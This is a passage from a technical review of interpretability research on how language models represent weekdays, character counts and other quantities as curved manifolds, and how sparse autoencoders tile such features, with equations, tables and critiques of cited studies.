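Gupta and colleagues also mapped sensitivity inside and outside the ring, using the combined effect of small changes in all directions. Regions of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from each day like the spokes of a wheel. But on the ring itself, this combined sensitivity was only 12% higher between days than at the days themselves in Llama, 30% higher in Mistral and 1% higher in GPT-2 XL.

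The sevenfold pattern may arise because the output has seven separate words for the days, which could impose steps on an otherwise continuous code. When the researchers removed the weekday words from the output probabilities, the effect shrank but the pattern remained.

The steps are compatible with the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw. On the same kind of weekday question, Gupta and colleagues found steps when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and a smooth response when they steered the final token at layer 28. The weekday token holds the starting day, and the final token holds the answer. Shortly before the output, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday can divide the probability between the two words even if the model has no concept of a time between those days.

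### Looking for something between the days

Time of day is the most natural candidate for what the points between weekdays represent. Engels and colleagues found that expressions for early times shift a weekday's activation towards the previous day, and those for late times shift it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle might be continuous.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with sentences that named a clock time and a day. If position on the ring represented time continuously, the hours of one day would spread over about 51 degrees, the distance between neighbouring days on an evenly spaced ring, or up to 26 degrees on either side of the day's average. The clock times shifted the position in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar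 amounts. Almost all the variation between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

Clearer evidence came from an intervention on unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which measured changes in the hour the model predicted next. Moving the representation of Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. Moving it the same distance along the difference between "early" and "late", with the component along the ring removed, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier in one direction and 1.1 hours later in the other. The model therefore represents time of day in a way that affects its predictions, but not as a position between weekdays. The small shifts that Engels and colleagues found are real, but they do not seem to encode the time.

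Uncertainty between two days could also fill the gaps. In the hidden Markov experiments, a belief split between two states lies on the straight line between them. If the same holds for weekdays, an even split between two days would put the activation at an angle halfway between them and closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that ranged from "always on Monday, never on Wednesday" to the reverse, with "sometimes" for both in the middle, and read the activation at the final full stop.

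As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved inward by 21–27% but stayed at about the same angle, close to one of the two named days. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke instead. This resembles what Olah called intensity as scaling, where lower confidence gives a shorter vector in the same direction. The pattern is clearest for days two or three apart, because the two groups overlap when the days are neighbours.

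Wurgaft and colleagues had found a related separation in Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked the model to count forward by up to 20 days, it was less certain for larger steps, and the averages for small and large steps formed separate circles. Moving around each circle still changed the day in order. So in both models, confidence varies in a different direction from the day.

Gupta and colleagues took almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day of the week. At first, the activations for each day were so scattered that they seemed to fill the spaces between days. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter had come from contexts that shifted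 all seven days together, not from movement around the ring.

Every excerpt in this test ended in a weekday name, so the test could not reveal other words that belong between the days. In Mistral 7B, for example, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday. This suggests that the gaps are not entirely empty, although one such word does not make the ring continuous.

Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a natural activation, since it is not fully understood why activations have stable regions. The higher sensitivity between days could depend on the particular spline. Most importantly, weekdays are a discrete concept, so seven separate states may be the right way to represent them. The researchers suggest testing colour next, by moving an early-layer activation through a series of similar hues to see whether the response changes steadily or still jumps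 from one colour word to the next.

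## How a model counts characters on a curved manifold

Unlike weekdays, positions in a text take hundreds of values, and language models arrange these along curves too.

### The helix in GPT-2's position table

GPT-2 has a table of 1,024 learned vectors, one for each token position, and adds the matching vector to each token's initial vector. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions hold about 90% of the variance in GPT-2-small's table, and that the vectors form a helix in those dimensions. Eight of nine GPT-2 models had a clear helix. Yedidia could not explain the helix, but normalisation may be part of the reason, because it rescales every activation and so makes it hard for a model to encode position by vector length alone. Gibson (2025) found that the position vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions,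 which fits this idea.

GPT-2's helix is weaker evidence than a count the model learned to compute from the text would be. GPT-2 looks up each token's position in a table, so the helix shows only how training arranged that table.

### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Source code, emails and scanned books often have lines of limited width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, but its input tokens don't include character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this. They rewrapped prose at widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

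In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters, and the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 including the space before it, so a line break has to come first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 and fits on the same line.

The prompt doesn't include the line-length limit. Its first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79, and some doubt is justified because "aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52.

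### Adding up token lengths

Haiku's initial token vectors already contain information about each token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a count. In the first layer, each important head attends to the last line break for the first s tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. With an average token length of about 4 characters, the head's output favours a count of

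4s while it attends to the line break, and 4(s + r) once it no longer does

For example, a head with s = 4 and r = 8 favours 16 characters early in the line and 48 later. It also corrects its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

Each head in the first layer writes along nearly a single direction, so it gives only a crude estimate of the character count. But the heads shift attention away from the line break at different points, so their summed outputs form a curve. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the count from the summed output of five of these heads with an R² of 0.93, and from 11 heads in the first two layers with an R² of 0.97.

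### Why the curve has ripples

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six principal components. In the first three, the curve looks like a helix. A linear probe could still predict the character count from the activations with an R² of 0.985.

They also found ten crosscoder latents that each respond to a range of character counts, much as place cells respond to parts of a room. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. One latent is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

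Placing the counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between the two, and fitting it into so few dimensions produces ripples.

The earlier similarity table for the twelve months, in which each month resembles only its neighbours, shows how this happens. Keeping only its five strongest eigenvectors gives the closest approximation that five dimensions allow. After rescaling to unit length, the cosine similarities are:

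| Months apart | Intended similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 |

As two points on the curve get further apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Engineers call this ringing, and it occurs whenever a sharp peak is built from a few slow waves. It appears on the curve as ripples. Haiku's representations of character counts show the same pattern, with negative similarities at medium distances and positive ones further away.

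Gurnee and colleagues call such curves optimal, but this assumes that neighbouring counts should have similar representations and distant counts unrelated ones. Ripples also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours along the curve and repelling all the others.

### Rotating one count against another

The model also has to compare the current count with the line width. Each line-break token encodes the width of the line it ends, on a curve similar to the one for the character count. How Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines is still unknown.

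An attention head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and an earlier activation by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much it attends to the earlier token. In certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the two curves relative to each other. On a single circle, with count i at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk, a rotation by ωε gives the score

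cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. On a straight line, the score would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the edge.

A head with ε = 8 gives a score of 1 when the width is 50 and the count is 42, as in the "aluminum" prompt. If one turn of the circle covers 150 characters, a count of 39 still scores 0.99, so the score barely separates the two counts. On a faster circle that repeats every 30 characters, 39 scores only 0.81, but 12 also scores 1. The slow circle can rule out 12, which scores only 0.31 on it. A curve that combines slow and fast waves can therefore locate the edge more precisely than either circle alone.

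This comparison requires a rippled curve that a linear map can slide along itself. Curves built from sine waves have this property, though most rippled curves do not. Gurnee and colleagues found that sine waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's count curve than the same number of principal components.

A single boundary head cannot distinguish all distances to the edge. For instance, one head's output was similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs form a two-dimensional curve that separates the distances more evenly.

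### A plane between "break" and "continue"

Near the end of the network, Haiku combines the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. The two quantities varied in nearly orthogonal subspaces, with only moderate curvature, so a plane could separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

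If each quantity is a single coordinate, the "tin" prompt lies at (8, 4) and the "aluminum" prompt at (8, 9). The word length minus the remaining space is −4 for "tin" and 1 for "aluminum", so a threshold between 0 and 1 gives the right decision in both cases.

On real text, the plane fitted to the averages gave an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position before a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly. The plane is only a partial explanation because it does not cover words made of several tokens.

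### Interventions and "visual illusions"

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from one early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They then altered the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace, at two tokens and three layers, was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar intervention on the remaining space also worked.

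These experiments show that the subspaces carry the counts that Haiku uses. The evidence for the rotation, which the experiments do not test, comes from the heads' weights and attention patterns.

The illusions are another test of the counting heads. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", a marker in code diffs. If these heads count the characters in a line, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disturb the count. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt did disrupt the line-break prediction.

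Gurnee and colleagues compared 180 two-character strings inserted at the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that strongly disrupted this prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "||". Strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to have larger effects, which is consistent with the proposed mechanism. The illusion also worked when the researchers asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter.

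### What open models reproduce

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activations, so they have looked for the same curve in models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count. For each model, the table gives the best layer and the share of variance in that layer's average activations explained by three principal components.

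| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The models with high probe scores had smooth curves ordered by count, while GPT-2's curve was less coherent. Unlike in Haiku, the best layer was never among the first two. Three dimensions usually captured most of the curve.

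Probe scores were a poor guide to how well models predicted line breaks. Pythia-160m had a slightly higher probe score than Pythia-410m but predicted 36% of line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for the larger model. The Gemma-3 models reached 64–75%, even though the 4B model had a weak probe result. GPT-2 models of all sizes stayed below 20%, so the much smaller Pythia-410m did far better than GPT-2-XL. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data matters more than size for this task.

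They describe the curves as helices, but the evidence for repeated turns is weak. In Llama's first two components, the angle advances by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, or about 290 degrees over the whole line, which is less than one turn. The horseshoe that Karkada and colleagues derived for calendar years would sweep about 250 degrees in the same kind of plot. The fitted period of about 155 characters may also just reflect the line width, which was 150 characters in every document. Repeating the analysis with other widths would test this.

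Sinii and Balagansky's evidence is correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three leading count components at layer 5 sharply increased its line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained small additions to the weights, either to predict line breaks or only to move the count activations towards an ideal helix:

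| Version of Llama | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained towards the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training towards the helix nearly halved the error without any feedback on the model's answers. But the helix barely changed in the version with the lowest error. When the researchers copied only the three helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The count curve therefore matters for the task, but noise in these coordinates is not the main cause of the original model's errors.

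These two studies examine the curve but not the heads that build it or compare it with the line width. The closest result on the comparison step is from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen's *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026). In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they found a circuit that compares the current position with a goal length, for example when the model writes a sentence of fixed length that must end in a given word. They report that it uses the same geometric pattern as the frontier model studied earlier. However, the circuit tracks how many tokens are left, so this result does not reproduce the character count.

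### Latents or geometry

Rebuilding Haiku's activations from the ten latents alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' dictionary vectors. But describing a boundary head with ten latents for the count and ten for the width would take 100 pairwise interactions, while the geometric description needs one rotation and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a tax on explanations that use latents.

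The researchers needed the latents to find the curve. They first tried probes and patching, but these attempts failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. From the latents, they learned that the model tracks the character count and the line width separately, and that the width appears only at line breaks. For the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as predicting "aluminum", they had no curve to use and relied on latents throughout.

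The division into ranges may also partly reflect the network's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied a dictionary trained to imitate an MLP in Gemma 3 4B. Of eight latents with a clear peak at some character count, seven closely followed the response of a single neuron in that MLP, so in this layer at least, the ranges don't come only from dictionary learning.

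Researchers can also use geometry to work out which components to look for next. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that its nearly one-dimensional output could not produce a curved representation of the remaining space. They predicted that other heads supplied the missing curvature, and then found those heads.

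## What sparse autoencoders do with curved features

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve in six dimensions, yet Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for them, each active on its own range of counts. This is called tiling the curve. Sparse autoencoders tile curves because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty, and for a circle one can calculate the reduction exactly.

### Why many latents can cost less than a few

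Suppose an SAE must reconstruct points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE that uses the circle's two axes needs four latents, one for each direction along each axis. These four reconstruct every point exactly, but almost every point activates two of them. The SAE could instead space N dictionary vectors evenly around the circle and activate only the one nearest each point.

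If a point lies at an angle θ from the nearest vector, the best strength is cos θ, and the remaining squared error is sin²θ. Each latent covers the angles from −π/N to π/N, so the mean squared error is

(N/2π) ∫ sin²θ dθ = (N/2π) (π/N − sin(2π/N)/2) = 1/2 − sin(2π/N) / (4π/N)

The points have length 1, so this is also the share of their squared length that the SAE misses. Suppose each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss:

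| Arrangement | Active latents | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 latents on the axes | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 4 tiles | 1 | 0.182 | 0.1 | 0.282 |
| 8 tiles | 1 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.150 |
| 24 tiles | 1 | 0.006 | 0.1 | 0.106 |

Eight tiles already beat the exact solution. For large N the error is about π²/(3N²), so doubling the number of tiles cuts it to a quarter.

Many SAEs penalise the sum of the strengths instead of the number of active latents, and tiling then helps less. An SAE can reconstruct a point exactly from the two vectors on either side of it, and the two strengths add up to 1.27 on average with 4 vectors, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. At a penalty of 0.1 per unit of strength, going from 4 to 24 vectors lowers the loss only from 0.127 to 0.101. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*,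 trained SAEs with this penalty on a circle and found that adding latents reduced the loss slightly, until it levelled off at dozens of latents.

### When common manifolds use up the dictionary

A latent that refines a circle is not available for another feature. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i is present with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

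p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … , with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Real SAEs violate both assumptions, as the paper acknowledges.

A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent, so if all features were like this, a larger SAE would learn rarer ones. But it can instead keep adding latents to a manifold it already represents. Suppose the circle above is present in 10% of activations. A 25th tile lowers the loss by about 0.000045, while learning a present-or-absent feature of length 1 that occurs in one activation in 100,000 lowers it by at most 0.00001. The gain from adding another tile falls to that level at about 40 tiles. Manifolds with more dimensions can use far more latents, because halving the distance between tiles takes twice as many tiles on a curve but 64 times as many on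 a six-dimensional surface.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger learns only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were yes-or-no features. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

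Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, they found that latents' firing frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, the slope in their own formula is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative and rule out the harmful case. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) reports slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 for other SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which would put α between 0 and 0.2. Since β was about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, either case remains possible. Tiling would also distort these estimates, because they assume one latent per feature.

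Michaud and colleagues' SAEs stopped tiling when the points also varied in distance from the origin, which they consider probably the best argument against the harmful case. With distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, as in the solution that uses the axes. Features that vary in intensity have this shape, and GPT-2's weekday cone is an example.

A likely reason is that these SAEs used fixed thresholds. A latent that responds to a point straight ahead at distance 0.5 also responds to points at distance 2 that are up to 75 degrees away, so it cannot respond to only a narrow range of angles. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation, does not have this problem, because the dictionary vector closest in angle has the largest dot product at any distance. Michaud and colleagues tested only designs with thresholds, so their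 result may not extend to TopK SAEs.

They also looked for crowded vectors in Gemma Scope. Twenty-four latents evenly spaced on a circle would each have a neighbour at a cosine similarity of 0.97, but only 10 to 100 latents in some of the SAEs had neighbours that close. In the one SAE they examined further, none of these neighbours fired in over 250 million tokens, so they were not tiling anything. This is good evidence against hundreds of latents crowding onto one circle. It is weaker evidence against crowding on manifolds with more dimensions, since even a thousand random directions in a seven-dimensional space have nearest neighbours at a cosine similarity of only about 0.9.

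### Capture, shattering and dilution

Counting latents does not show how they divide the work. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- In *capture*, one fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a small error. The group is no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension, and its members fire together with varying strengths, like coordinates.
- In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region, and latents for different regions hardly ever fire together.
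- In *dilution*, several latents fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The sets overlap, but no small group covers the whole manifold.

Shattering would give each day of the week its own latent. Under dilution, a text about Tuesday might activate one latent for Tuesday, another for the start of the week and a third for working days.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that low reconstruction error implies capture under certain conditions. For a manifold in k dimensions, some group of k dictionary vectors must span its subspace, and the cosine between any two vectors in the dictionary must stay below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle this limit is 1/3, so the vectors must be more than about 71 degrees apart. A dictionary that tiles the circle with eight vectors fails this condition because neighboring vectors are only 45 degrees apart. The proof also assumes an ideal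 encoder that searches for the best latents, whereas a real SAE selects them in a single step.

To see which arrangement SAEs learn, the researchers built data from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each and placed all 48 in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points on four manifolds, plus slight noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

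As the number of active latents grew, the SAEs moved from shattering through capture to dilution. The best number for capture is less certain because two measures gave different answers. Reconstruction from small groups peaked at about 4 active latents, while statistics on which latents fire together separated the manifolds most clearly at about 8 to 16. The second range seems more plausible for full capture, since four manifolds with an average ambient dimension of 2.6 need about ten coordinates in total. The benchmark is also probably easier than a language model. The ambient dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to slightly less than 128, so each manifold could in principle have had its own subspace.

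### Five designs on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of layer-19 activations from Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They compared five designs:

| Design | How it limits active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the strengths |
| JumpReLU | Sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero |
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest latents for each activation |
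| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a batch, so the number can vary between activations |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK, but nested parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation |

For each concept, such as temperature or colour, they added latents one by one, each time choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. On average across concepts and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the ambient dimension, then levelled off. They concluded that SAEs dilute these manifolds.

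Some of the excess is unavoidable because latents cannot be negative. Covering every direction around the origin in k dimensions therefore takes at least k + 1 latents, or 2k if they come in opposite pairs. But Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted groups as often ten times larger than the ambient dimension, which is more than this constraint can explain.

Individual latents often responded to a recognisable range of values. Goodfire's companion article, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of the temperature curve. The SAE's design affected the boundaries between ranges. On the weekday manifold, TopK latents divided the space by angle, while standard SAE latents divided it along straight lines.

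It is less clear that the latents for years tile a curve. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the decade and others to the ones digit, firing every ten years. A latent for years ending in 7 does not cover one region of a curve that runs from early years to late ones. It may respond to a position on a separate circle for the last digit, or just to the token "7", because Llama 3 splits 1987 into "198" and "7" and the researchers read the activation at the last token. If the decade and the last digit are separate features, the larger number of latents reflects two features rather than one diluted manifold. Testing a model that has a single token for each year would help distinguish these explanations.

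### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, which is a problem if latents are supposed to be a model's basic concepts. Bhalla and colleagues propose that manifolds cause some of this instability. When latents tile a circle, rotating them all together around it changes every latent's vector but leaves the reconstruction error the same, so training does not favor any one position.

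Their comparison of different SAEs fits this explanation. The dictionary vectors and the latents' responses to random text matched only weakly across SAEs, but responses to points on a particular manifold matched closely. However, the manifold result is partly expected, since any SAE that reconstructs the points well must preserve their arrangement. The comparison also mixed several SAE designs. A more direct test would be to train one design from several random starts and check whether latents on curves vary more across runs than the others.

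Instability can also have causes other than manifolds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions for stability that depend on which features occur together and how they are aligned. For example, two features are unstable if every input contains at least one of them and their vectors point in similar directions, whether or not they belong to a curve. The rotation argument is also weak for weekdays, because their activations cluster at seven points.

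Bhalla and colleagues also explain why steering with a single latent often fails. On the weekday circle, Monday lies at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Adding the Tuesday vector to Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between the two days in angle but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either day. Adding a larger multiple turns the activation further towards Tuesday but also moves it further from the centre, so reaching Tuesday requires removing the Monday vector as well as adding the Tuesday one.

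This argument is based on geometry. They steered smoothly between average activations but did not compare the result with steering by single latents. The explanation also does not predict which latents will fail at steering. Increasing the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent did change Claude's output, and latents that represent no known curve can fail for other reasons, such as firing on several unrelated kinds of text.

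### Patterns across the whole dictionary

Tiling should also affect how the dictionary's vectors are arranged overall. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that superposition alone does not predict that weekday vectors lie in order around a circle. In a dictionary of unrelated features, the vectors would be spread out nearly at random. Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for departures from this randomness at three scales in Gemma 2 2B in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024).

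At the smallest scale, "The Geometry of Concepts: Sparse Autoencoder Feature Structure" searches for parallelograms like the one formed by king, queen, man and woman. Grouping similar differences between pairs of dictionary vectors produced mostly noise. The paper then examines the model's activations for pairs such as Austria and Vienna or Switzerland and Bern. In the earliest layer, the differences within these pairs depended mainly on word length, which is irrelevant to the relation between a country and its capital.

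Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which takes labelled groups, here one for each relation, and finds directions along which the groups differ a lot but their members differ little. The parallelograms became much clearer. However, with few examples and many dimensions, the method can also tighten meaningless groups, so word pairs left out of the analysis would be a better test. The result also concerns activations, so it does not show that SAE vectors form parallelograms. Tiling does not explain the parallelograms either, because they came from relations between words and not from latents that divide up one concept.

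At the middle scale, they recorded which of about 16,000 latents fired within the same 256 tokens, using 50,000 documents. They then grouped the latents using only these records, not the dictionary vectors. With two groups, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

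Latents in the same group also tended to have similar vectors. A classifier predicted a latent's group from its vector with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random vectors. The agreement between these groups and groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above chance. These figures rule out coincidence but do not measure how strong the pattern is, because with thousands of latents even a slight tendency is highly statistically significant.

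Tiling could explain small clusters, such as latents for different weekdays, which appear in the same documents and share a plane, but it is a poor explanation for thousands of latents that have only code in common. A shared component, like the "animal" part of "mammal" and "bird", is enough to produce such a group. Even if this component is only half as long as each latent's specific part, any two of the latents have a cosine of 0.2. SAEs fold general features into specific ones. In feature absorption, a latent for words beginning with S may fail to fire on "short" because the latent for that word represents the general feature instead. The clusters may also come from the model itself, since the small networks in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* formed clusters of related words without any SAE.

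At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how evenly the vectors spread over all dimensions. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which give the variance along each principal component, fell roughly as a power law. The slope was about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24 and −0.47 at layer 12, where the tenth eigenvalue was therefore about a third of the first. They did not explain the power law or why it was steepest in the middle layers.

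Of the three patterns, this one has been tested most directly. Peter and Søgaard trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on an early layer of the same model and found slopes of −0.54 to −0.72, so the power law does not depend on one set of SAEs. But Li and colleagues found shallow slopes in early layers, and Peter and Søgaard's slopes are steeper than even the one Li and colleagues found at layer 12, so the difference between layers remains in doubt.

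*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that SAE vectors for DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels, are also unevenly spaced, forming clusters and opposite pairs and spreading over fewer dimensions than evenly spaced vectors would.

Tiling could produce a power law in the eigenvalues. If n latents tile a circle in its own plane, they add about n/2 to each of two eigenvalues, while a latent with its own direction adds 1 to a single eigenvalue (before dividing by the number of latents). In Michaud and colleagues' model, the number of latents on the i-th most common manifold falls as i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)), so the eigenvalues would fall at the same rate. For circles with one tile active at a time, β is 2, so α = 0.5 gives a slope of −0.5, close to the −0.47 at layer 12. This is weak evidence, because α is uncertain and the model requires a separate subspace for every feature, which is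 impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Components shared among latents would also produce a few large eigenvalues.

The SAE's design can also change the pattern while the model stays the same. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares standard SAEs, which select all their latents at once, with a design that selects them one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The standard encoders favour nearly orthogonal vectors, while the step-by-step encoder allows closely aligned ones as long as they do not fire together. One could test whether tiling causes the power law by replacing each group of latents that tiles a known curve with a few vectors that span the curve's subspace, then checking whether the slope becomes shallower.

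## Methods built to find subspaces and manifolds

An SAE describes activations with single directions, so researchers who want a whole curve have to piece it together afterwards. Several newer methods search for subspaces or curves directly. Some need a label for every activation, some start from an existing SAE, and others need only a large set of activations.

### Testing candidate shapes

When activations are labelled, one can propose a shape and measure how well they fit it. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) expresses each shape as a rule for the distance between two labels. Dates, for example, are numbered from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. On a line, the distance is the difference between the numbers, so these two dates are as far apart as possible. On a circle, it is 2 sin(πδ),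 where δ is the shorter of the two distances around the year, so the two dates are neighbours. For clusters, the distance is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones.

Their method then looks for a linear map W into three dimensions that reproduces these distances, by minimising

sum over all pairs of ( |W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

The best candidate is the shape with the lowest stress, which is the error on activations left out of the fit. In prompts about three people and their dates, a circle usually fitted best when the model had to put the dates in order. When the question was who was born in spring, clusters were a better fit for the activations at the end of the prompt. For city names, a sphere fitted best in all three models tested.

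A map with thousands of inputs can easily fit noise, so Tiblias and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times. They also resampled the data 500 times to distinguish between shapes with similar scores, and ran controls with randomised labels. In one task, −log(stress), for which higher is better, was 2.2 to 2.6 with the true labels and about 0.5 with random ones.

Cross-validation protects less against imposing a shape on separate clusters. If each weekday had its own orthogonal direction, a linear map could place the seven days on a circle, on a line or anywhere else, and it would still place new sentences about the same days correctly. This may be one reason different shapes often had similar scores. Leaving every date in May out of the fitting data would expose such a map, because fitting the other months would not make it place May between April and June.

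Tiblias and colleagues also added random noise to the subspaces they had found, at the date's token in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The model's accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore depends on information in these subspaces, but noise would destroy that information whatever its shape.

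### Learning the curve from labels

The manifold probe that Modell used on release years and places needs labels but no candidate shape. It fits a function f of the year z and the weights w of a linear probe together, by minimising

sum of (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ|w|² + μ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 and w = 0 would be a perfect solution. The last term penalises sharp bends, which prevents f from giving every year an unrelated value. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A regression then finds the vector uₖ that the activations contain for each function, and the curve is

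φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

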